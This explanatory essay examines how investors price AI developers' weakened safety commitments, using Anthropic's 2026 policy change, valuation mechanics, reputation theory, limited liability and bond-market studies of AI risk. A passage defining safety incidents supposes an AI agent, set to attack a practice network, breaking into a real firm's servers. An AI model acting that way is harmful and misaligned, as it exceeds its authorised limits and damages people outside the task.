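# How investors respond when private AI developers weaken their safety commitments

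## AI developers, their investors and the meaning of safety backsliding

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about safety, called safety commitments. A developer might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities, to restrict who can use it, or to delay or halt its work if the tests go badly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first broad set of commitments in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks setting out such commitments, but developers still decide much of what they promise and can change it later. Safety backsliding means weakening, dropping or breaking a safety commitment.

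Investors matter because AI developers depend on their money. OpenAI reported an operating loss of around $13.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, and it has to cover that loss with outside funding. An investor who objects to a weakened safety commitment can offer less for the shares or decline to invest.

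On 12 February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Twelve days later it dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. On 28 May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets these dates side by side but disclaims any knowledge that the money caused the change of policy. Nor does the later funding round by itself show that investors approved of the change or didn't mind it.

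The dates alone support neither conclusion. Anthropic (2026) reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion in its February announcement and more than $47 billion in its May announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Run rate therefore more than tripled while the valuation grew about two and a half times, so buyers paid roughly $27 per dollar of run rate in February and less than $21 in May. That drop could be a penalty for weakening safety commitments, although buyers normally pay a lower multiple once they think a company's fastest growth is behind it. The February buyers may also have known that the commitments would be weakened, in which case they had already allowed for it in the price they paid.

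### Weakened promises, accidents and pauses

Backsliding, accidents and pauses need to be considered separately, because a rise or fall in a developer's value would mean something different after each. News coverage tends to group them together.

Safety backsliding means weakening a promise about safety. According to Semafor, Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to halt training when a model reached a set threshold, unless the company could be certain of safety. The version of 24 February 2026 relies instead on targets that Anthropic (2026) called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". According to Williams and Freund, the main justification for the change was that a developer that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals.

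Observers disagree about how large a retreat this was. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors failed to match them, and they note that the new version removed no protection already in place. The commentator thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The change counts as backsliding on either view because it weakened a public promise, though calling it backsliding does not imply anything about whether the decision was sensible. The revision also made additions, including a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, so an investor who reacted to the new policy was reacting to the additions as well as the weaker promise.

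A safety incident is an event in which a developer's AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. For example, a developer might set an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to attack a practice network, and the agent might break into a real firm's servers. The developer would then face repair bills and perhaps lawsuits, even if it had kept all its promises.

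Tightening safety as a precaution is the opposite of backsliding. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (how well a model follows people's intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision as proactive and not prompted by any incident. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher, after a weekend of unconfirmed rumours that the company had found a way to break encryption.

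Weakening a safety commitment costs a developer nothing on the day and may save it money later, whereas a pause delays its work from the start and an accident can cost it money whatever it had promised. If an accident prompts a pause, an observer will struggle to tell investors' reaction to the pause from a slow reaction to the accident.

### What each kind of investor wants

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, endowments and rich individuals, buys shares in young companies, and has to return the proceeds within a fixed period, commonly about ten years. It wants those shares to fetch a higher price at the next funding round, in a takeover or on the stock exchange. Anthropic's listing gave its early backers that higher price, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company once trailed OpenAI and Google. Asset managers such as T.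 Rowe Price and Fidelity, which join the largest rounds, have much the same aim. These investors care about a broken safety promise mainly if it will hurt the business or bother the next buyer.

Strategic investors are companies that invest partly to gain a customer, a supplier or access to technology. Amazon, for example, committed $50 billion to OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reports that, with the investment, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon's cloud business became the exclusive outside cloud provider for OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's suppliers also invested in it, with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC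 buying $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's account of its filing.

An investor that sells chips or cloud services to the developer can afford to pay more for shares than they are worth as an investment alone, because part of its return comes from those sales. The price it pays is therefore a poor guide to what it thinks of the developer's conduct.

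Sovereign investors are funds that a state owns or directs. Singapore's GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's February funding round, and two other sovereign investors, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX, also took part. In public, these funds talk mostly about returns. GIC (2026) cited Anthropic's growth in revenue and large customers, and one of its investment chiefs credited the company with "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale". Twelve days later, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and in May GIC co-led the next round. A press release is weak evidence of why a fund invested, in either February or May.

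States may also want assured access to a technology that they cannot build at home, though this motive is hard to document. ActuIA's *Anthropic at $965B* treats the absence of European public money from the May round as a gap, because Anthropic does business in Europe. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, put $3 billion into Elon Musk's developer xAI in February 2026. Humain could be classed as either a sovereign or a strategic investor.

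Many investors own stakes in rival developers. MGX, Coatue and Sequoia Capital have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI over a broken safety promise, a fund that held both would lose less than a fund that held only Anthropic.

### How a private share gets its price

A private company's shares get a new price only when someone negotiates a purchase, which may happen twice a year or less, while the share price of a large publicly traded company changes every few seconds during trading hours.

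A private company's valuation is set mainly in funding rounds, when it issues new shares and agrees a price for them with one or more lead investors. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation. In its March round, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which gives the $852 billion reported in headlines. Some of the $122 billion was conditional, so the $852 billion included money that OpenAI might never receive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reported that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can.

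The gain on existing shares between two funding rounds is the difference between the old post-money valuation and the new pre-money valuation. By this measure, Anthropic went from $380 billion to $900 billion, since $65 billion of the $965 billion was new investment.

Investors in a funding round usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The standard right is a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold for a low price, preferred shareholders get their money back before common shareholders get anything. If the company sells for a high price, the preferred shareholders convert to common shares and take their percentage of the sale price.

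In a hypothetical example, a developer has 90 million common shares, and a fund pays $100 million for 10 million new preferred shares, or $10 each. The post-money valuation is $10 times all 100 million shares, or $1 billion. Everyone expects one of two equally likely outcomes, a sale for $1.5 billion or a fire sale for $50 million. The example ignores interest and attitudes to risk.

| | Sale for $1.5 billion | Sale for $50 million | Average |
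|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's 10 million preferred shares | $150 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| 90 million common shares | $1,350 million | $0 | $675 million |
| Whole company | $1,500 million | $50 million | $775 million |

The fund paid a fair price for its shares. But the company is worth $775 million on average, not the headline $1 billion, which is calculated as if every common share (worth $7.50) had the fund's protection.

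The terms of a deal can also hide a discount. Suppose the developer had dropped a safety promise just before the round, so buyers expected the good sale to bring only $1.3 billion. On the terms above, the fund's stake would be worth $90 million, and it would offer $9 a share. But the founders want to avoid press reports of a lower valuation, so they guarantee the fund at least $150 million in a good sale. The stake is then worth $100 million again, the price stays at $10 and the valuation stays at $1 billion. The company's average value has still fallen from $775 million to $675 million, and the employees and founders bear the whole loss.

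Actual share terms distort valuations on a similar scale. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used the financial terms in legal filings to price each class of share separately at 135 American "unicorns" (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). Reported post-money valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double. At fair value, almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion (Cornerstone Research, *Challenges in the Valuation of VC Backed Companies*, 2022). An earlier version of the study covered 116 companies and found all of them overvalued (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Two headline valuations are therefore comparable only if similar rights came with the shares. These results can't be used to correct the valuations of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose terms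 may be milder or harsher than those of an average unicorn ten years ago.

Investors can also buy existing shares from employees or early investors in a secondary sale, from which the company receives no money. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which buyers offer one price to many holders at once. These sales can provide a share price between funding rounds, but the company often controls who may sell and how much. The shares sold may also be common shares without the protections that buyers in the last round obtained.

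### Who is private and who is listed in December 2026

OpenAI is still private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that by 6 November OpenAI had received roughly $11 billion from investors including Coatue and T. Rowe Price. This was the first part of a round at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI was still struggling to fill the rest of the round when TechCentral.ie reported that the company had moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027.

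Anthropic has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal calculates that the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only shares already issued, or about $1.5 trillion including those that employees and others have a right to receive. Comparing a private valuation with a public one therefore requires checking which share count each is based on.

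xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has no price of its own. It belongs to Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, and Nairametrics expected Humain's stake to turn into SpaceX shares. A SpaceX shareholder who worries about xAI's safety record can sell only by giving up the rockets too. Among developers elsewhere, China's DeepSeek was close to a private round of $12 billion in October.

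Anthropic also made a new promise on the day it listed. Amodei said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If Anthropic breaks this promise, its investors can respond within minutes, which was not possible in February.

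### Discount, reward and ignore

Investors can respond to backsliding in three ways. They discount the company if they value it at less than they would have without the backsliding, reward it if they value it at more, and ignore the event if they value it the same.

Investors' response to Anthropic's weakened commitment is the difference between its $965 billion valuation in May and what it would have been worth then had it kept its pause pledge. If it would have been valued at $1 trillion with the pledge intact, investors applied a $35 billion discount, even though the valuation had more than doubled since February. If it would have been valued at $900 billion, they added a $65 billion premium. Any claim about the response therefore rests on an estimate, because the valuation with the pledge intact can't be observed.

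A bad benchmark can make investors seem to reward or punish a company's safety decisions. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was about 47% above its March valuation, which could be read as a reward for whatever it did on safety in between, and about 11% below the $1.4 trillion it first sought for the autumn round, which could be read as a discount. But the $1.4 trillion was only an asking price, and Hindustan Times attributed the cut to a fall in AI shares, worry about infrastructure spending, and possible obstacles to new data centres after the American midterm elections. A useful benchmark would be the price, in the same market, of an OpenAI identical in everything except its safety record.

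An unchanged valuation can also hide disagreement among buyers. Some may lower their valuation of a developer because they now think an accident is more likely, while others raise theirs because they expect it to release products sooner, and these changes may cancel out.

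## How a weakened safety promise could raise or lower a developer's value

Many of a developer's safety promises are voluntary, so courts will rarely enforce them. If the developer weakens a promise, the first harm to it will probably come from customers, staff and officials, who will deal with it on worse terms. Economists have worked out when the threat of this response is strong enough to make a company keep its promises.

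### Why a company keeps a promise that no court enforces

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will supply the quality it promised if buyers can't check it before paying and no court will enforce the deal. They assumed that managers care only about money. They also assumed that buyers tell one another everything, so a seller that cheats one customer loses all its future sales of the better product.

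Even then, the threat of losing customers can fail to keep a seller honest. Strong competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the better product, so an honest seller earns nothing extra from future sales. It then loses nothing by making the cheaper version and selling it once at the higher price. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for the minimum quality, so nobody makes the better product even though buyers want it.

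A price above cost can keep a seller honest. The seller earns the extra profit only while customers trust it, so it stays honest if the future profit, at its value today, exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay.

Suppose a developer earns an extra $1 billion a year, after paying for its safety work, because customers believe its promises. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that income is worth $1 billion ÷ 0.10, or $10 billion. Breaking the promises would forfeit this income, so it would raise the developer's value only if it brought gains worth more than $10 billion. If rivals start to make the same claims and the extra income falls to $500 million a year, gains worth just over $5 billion are enough.

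Growth makes honesty more attractive, because more of the company's sales lie in the future. If the $1 billion grew by 5% a year, it would be worth $20 billion. But Klein and Leffler show that no premium can keep a seller honest if everyone knows when it will go out of business. The seller will cheat in its final period, when it has no later sales to lose. Buyers know this and won't pay extra then, which leaves the seller with no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. Buyers can still trust the seller if the end date is uncertain.

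AI developers have no known date when they will shut down, but managers who think the next few models will decide who wins the market may care little about customers' goodwill after that. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its listing documents that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to do the research that improves AI.

Klein and Leffler also treat money that a company can't recover as collateral. A company that has signed long contracts with its suppliers loses more if its customers leave. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of its agreements for data-centre capacity. Those agreements make a loss of trust more expensive, but they also put pressure on the company to release products quickly enough to cover the payments.

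Klein and Leffler's theory fits AI safety imperfectly because it assumes buyers discover poor quality after one purchase. A customer could use an unsafe model for years without an accident and never learn it was unsafe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that without outside checks, less cautious developers can make similar safety claims at lower cost. A change to a published policy is easier to spot than a skipped test, so customers may punish a developer that openly revises its promise but fail to notice one that quietly ignores it.

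### The part of a loss that penalties do not explain

In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, Karpoff and Lott (1993) measured the fall in a company's share value after news of an alleged fraud, subtracted fines, damages and other legal costs, and attributed the rest to lost reputation. Legal costs made up only 5.5% of the average fall, according to a University of Washington summary.

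A later study, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, describes this remainder as the drop in the present value of a company's cash flows when investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with it. For example, a customer might demand a lower price, or a lender a higher interest rate. Reputational loss in this sense is an amount of money, so people can despise a company without causing such a loss if they keep buying from it on the same terms.

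The subtraction works less well when a developer weakens a safety promise. The profit from a fraud normally stops once the fraud comes to light, whereas the profit from weakening a promise is only beginning when the developer makes the change. Investors add that expected profit to the price while deducting the expected losses from lost trust, so estimating the reputational loss also requires estimating the gain.

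### What the developer gains and loses

The effect of a weaker promise on a developer's value has three parts:

Change in value = gain from faster release and lower compliance costs − lost trade with customers, staff and regulators − liability that the developer itself expects to pay

Each part is a present value, measured against the same company with its promise intact.

Weakening a safety promise lets a developer move faster only if the promise would have delayed a release. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that new models drive Anthropic's customer usage and therefore its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 45% over three months to $16.8 billion. thezvi considered this weak for Anthropic and linked it to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Releasing a model a few months earlier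 could therefore be worth a great deal. The gain would be small if no model was close to triggering a delay, or if rivals responded by dropping their own promises and sped up too.

Savings on the safety work itself are probably smaller. Anthropic said that safety took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, so even abandoning all of that work would free only a modest share.

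Investors may also read a weaker promise as a sign of what managers will do later. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount its shares for this reason. If a weaker promise convinces those investors that managers will choose revenue over caution, the discount might shrink.

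Weakening a safety promise can also lower a developer's value if customers leave. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Losing either could hurt the company badly. But a customer has little reason to switch if every rival's promises are just as weak. It may also care little about a promise that protects other people, such as one to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons, as long as the product works well for its own business.

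Staff who joined a developer because of its stance on safety may resign or want more money to stay. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. thezvi puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 and its revenue over the previous year at more than $6.6 million per employee. That average doesn't measure the cost of any one resignation, but losing a few people with rare skills could delay a model and cancel out some of the speed the developer expected to gain from the weaker promise.

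Regulators may respond to a weaker promise with investigations or new rules. But a developer can also lose government business by refusing to weaken its promise, so a weaker one might win business from some officials. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its tools in some offensive operations, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic has also warned investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing.

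The liability term is the added chance of an accident multiplied by its cost to the developer. That cost includes damages, repairs and withdrawing or retraining a model, and at worst the loss of the whole company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are "judgment-proof", or too poor to pay what a court orders. Anthropic, for example, had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. But according to the same paper, developers are unlikely under present law to be liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because the cause of those harms is hard to establish. The liability term excludes harm to outsiders that the developer never has to pay for. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises Anthropic for writing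 little about such harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer would be worth $800 billion with its promise intact. Weakening the promise lets it release models sooner, which adds 2% to its value, but the loss of trust subtracts 1%. The change also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that an accident destroys the company. The first column of figures below uses these assumptions, and the second only raises the value lost through reduced trust from 1% to 2%.

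| | Trust costs 1% | Trust costs 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Faster release | +$16 billion | +$16 billion |
| Lost trust | −$8 billion | −$16 billion |
| Added chance of losing the company | −$0.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Change in value | +$7.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |

The company's value rises by about 0.9% in the first case and falls by 0.1% in the second. With the other figures at their starting values, the change turns negative if the loss of trust exceeds 1.9%, if speed adds less than 1.1%, or if the added chance of losing the company exceeds 1 percentage point. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely for a real developer, so theory alone can't predict whether investors will value the company less or more.

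Investors may also disagree about how much the weaker promise raises the chance of losing the company. An investor who puts the increase at 2 percentage points but accepts every other figure would subtract $16 billion for that risk, and estimate that the change lowers the company's value by $8 billion overall.

The example also shows that subtracting known costs from the change in a company's value can give a misleading estimate of the effect on reputation. In the first case, lost trust costs the company $8 billion, but a larger gain from speed leaves its value up by $7.2 billion. Removing the $0.8 billion accident cost, as Karpoff and Lott removed legal costs, leaves an $8 billion gain that would be wrongly credited to reputation.

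### Safety as a selling point

In the example, caution mainly causes delay, but safety may also be part of what customers pay for. Anthropic told prospective investors that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

Weakening a safety promise could lower a developer's value even if nobody punishes the developer for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. In the model, the developer suffers no direct damage to its reputation and no liability for accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because a safer system saves the agencies money and they will pay more for it. A developer that cut its safety work would therefore lose revenue. This is a good reason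 to prevent faults that hurt paying customers, but a weaker reason to keep a promise about dangers to everyone else.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that independent audits could help developers win contracts with businesses and governments that hesitate to use AI, and could lower the cost of capital by giving insurers data on risk. If so, a developer could charge for safety that buyers can verify. It would then lose less value by dropping a promise nobody could check than by dropping a verifiable one.

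*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that companies can't charge a premium for spending on safety teams, testing and compliance. Yet it also cites a 2026 survey in which 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. Investors like these might want to pay more for a safer developer but struggle to identify one. Despite its confidence in the market, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

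Keeping a promise may also reduce the risk of strict regulation, since legislators have less reason to impose strict rules on developers that restrain themselves. If a strict law would cost the $800 billion developer 10% of its value, and weakening the promise makes that law 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost is $8 billion. Subtracting this cost would turn the $7.2 billion gain in the example into a $0.8 billion loss, unless the 1% loss of trust already includes it.

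A developer's own precautions only partly protect it from such a law, because a rival's accident could bring the same one. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic has warned that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if its own models caused no harm. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem in markets where buyers can't tell which company made a product. Poor quality from one seller reduces future sales for all of them, so each has less reason to maintain its own. Regulation might benefit a careful developer, though, if it forced careless rivals to slow down too.

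### What a rise or an unchanged price can mean

Investors who pay more for a developer after it weakens a promise may still dislike what it did. In the first case of the worked example, they expect lost trust and added danger to cost $8.8 billion, but they pay more because they expect speed to add $16 billion. They would prefer to gain the speed without losing the trust. Some may think the decision was wrong but buy anyway because they expect to make money. A lower price doesn't prove that investors object on principle either, since a buyer with no interest in safety will still pay less if they expect customers to leave.

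An unchanged price is harder to interpret because the gains and losses may have cancelled out, as they would in the example if lost trust cost exactly 1.9%.

Another possibility is that nobody believed the promise. If customers never paid extra for it and investors never expected it to delay a release, dropping it changes neither revenue nor release dates. Investors had some reason to doubt Anthropic's pause pledge before February 2026, because a footnote in the old policy made its protections depend on what competitors did.

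Anthropic had also departed from a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, though Obsolete noted that these lacked the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised.

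Investors may instead have believed that the promise mattered but expected the company to weaken it. Suppose weakening the promise reduces a developer's value by $8 billion, and investors already see a 75% chance that it will happen. They will have taken $6 billion off the price before the announcement, so the announcement removes only the remaining $2 billion. If they had been certain, the announcement would not have changed the price.

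In Klein and Leffler's model of contracts, a buyer who foresees that a seller will break its word likewise pays only for what it expects to receive, so in economic terms the seller has broken no contract. Developers also revise their policies often enough for investors to expect changes. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, although a new version may strengthen or weaken a commitment.

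## Why catastrophic AI risk may be missing from the price

In the worked example, weakening a promise added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would destroy an $800 billion developer, so investors subtracted $0.8 billion from its value. They would subtract the same amount if the accident also wrecked the world economy. Investors might therefore agree that a developer has become a danger to everyone and still pay almost as much for its shares.

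### Losses stop at the value of the company

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company can't pay what it owes, nobody can make them pay the rest. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that people and firms will take too little care if their assets are worth less than the harm they could do. This is true even under strict liability, which requires injurers to pay however careful they were.

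Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an $800 billion developer causes $50 trillion of harm, roughly five months of the world's economic output. The expected harm is $50 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $0.8 billion, or 1.6% of the total. Other people bear the remaining $49.2 billion. If the developer could remove the danger by spending $5 billion, society would gain a net $45 billion, but shareholders would lose a net $4.2 billion.

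This argument applies only to harm greater than the company's value. An $800 billion developer can pay for a $10 billion accident in full, so limited liability gives its investors no reason to ignore that risk. Shareholders also have more to lose as a developer grows. If the developer were worth $2 trillion, they would bear up to $2 billion of the $50 billion.

How much care an injurer takes also depends on whether the law makes it pay for any harm it causes (strict liability) or only for harm caused by carelessness (negligence). *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that an injurer that can't pay in full takes more care under strict liability than under negligence when precautions cost money, but can take less when they require only effort. A developer's main precautions, such as using computing power for tests and delaying sales, cost money.

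The $0.8 billion is also a ceiling, since victims can't always prove who caused their losses. If an accident did $200 billion of harm but courts awarded damages for only a tenth of it, shareholders would bear $20 billion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in reducing existential risk, although the paper's results depend heavily on how much it assumes people dislike risk. A developer's share price doesn't correct for this, because most of the benefit of extra safety would go to people who don't own the shares.

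### When nobody is left to collect

If AI killed everyone, a developer's shares would be worthless, but so would every other investment. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) assume that investors place no value today on payments that would arrive after human extinction. They show that, under this assumption, the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect if people survive.

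Suppose a developer's share and a government bond would each pay $100 in 2040 if humanity survives until then. If investors see a 10% chance that it won't, each is worth $90, ignoring interest. An investor who fears extinction gains nothing by selling the share to buy the bond. They could spend the money now instead, and if many people did so, the prices of all long-term investments would fall. The developer's shares might fall further than most because more of its profits lie in the distant future, but shares in a railway with equally distant profits would fall just as much.

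This reasoning applies almost only to extinction. If a catastrophe left investors alive but much poorer, they would badly need money, so they should pay less today for shares that would fail when it happened. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues the opposite about a disaster in which AI takes away people's income while AI companies prosper. Investors would buy AI shares as insurance against that disaster, so a greater danger of it could raise the price. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface. It offers a possible mechanism but no evidence that investors think this way.

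### Odds that nobody can measure

Car insurers set premiums using records of millions of accidents. Investors have no such record for AI catastrophes. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about four years ago. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, there would be a 99.6% chance of four years passing without one. If it were 1% a year, there would still be a 96.1% chance. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 is therefore almost no evidence about which figure is right, but expected losses for shareholders in an $800 billion developer would be $0.8 billion a year at the lower figure and $8 billion at the higher one.

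Not knowing the odds of a catastrophe is a poor reason to treat them as zero. An investor who considers 0.1% and 1% equally likely should use the average, 0.55%, and subtract $4.4 billion for each year of exposure. The lack of a historical record keeps the risk out of the price only if investors ignore risks they can't calculate. Some probably do, since an analyst who uses 0.55% in a valuation will have trouble defending it to a colleague who prefers 0.01%.

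Uncertainty of this kind can make the danger more important for society. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) studies risks with "fat tails", meaning that the chance of a loss shrinks slowly as the loss gets larger. It shows that when people have to learn about such a risk from limited data, the expected loss of welfare can grow without limit, so the worst outcomes dominate the calculation. The result depends on a strong assumption about how much people would give up to avoid losing nearly everything.

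Shareholders don't face the same calculation, because their losses stop growing once the company is bankrupt. In the table below, the developer is again worth $800 billion, and the chances are invented so that harm ten times as large is ten times less likely.

| Harm | Chance | Expected harm to everyone | Most that shareholders expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 1% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
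| $5 trillion | 0.1% | $5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $50 trillion | 0.01% | $5 billion | $0.08 billion |

Each row matters equally to society, but shareholders have almost no financial reason to think about the last one.

Short holding periods are a weaker explanation. An investor who plans to sell in two years, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% a year, faces only about a 1% chance of one before selling. But the next buyer should offer less because of the risk in later years, which lowers what the first investor will pay now. The risk drops out of the price only if each buyer expects the next one to ignore it. A venture fund might bet on that, and would be right to if later buyers already overlook the danger for the other reasons in this section.

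### Evidence from bond markets

Economists have looked for investors' beliefs about AI in the prices of government bonds, which don't depend on any one developer's profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both very good and very bad AI would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest version of the theory:

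Real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (aversion to risk × growth in consumption)

If risk aversion is 2, a common assumption, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk raises it by one.

Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. In their original online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that markets either expected no transformative AI for decades or were badly wrong. High rates would also have been hard to interpret, because the theory predicts them whether investors expect a boom or extinction.

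Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. Yields on American government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points.

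To test whether the falls in yields could be luck, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time when they used the 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck by the usual standard. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

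The theory had predicted that yields would rise on such news. In a simple model, the fall after an average release means that investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mixture. Extreme outcomes include extinction and abundance so great that money stops mattering. Across all 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a drop of nearly 3 percentage points in that yearly chance, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. In the first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they concluded that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their fear of extinction, or both. The July 2026 version leaves more explanations open.

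A change in the fear of extinction can't explain the whole result, because it would have affected ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity equally. Ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) offers a more optimistic explanation for the fall in yields. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer and lowers its yield. In the paper's estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. At that rate, a typical release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points to explain the fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which is some evidence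 against this explanation.

In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds fall behind and save more. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in his model drops to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, thinks cautious saving and better public finances could both be lowering rates.

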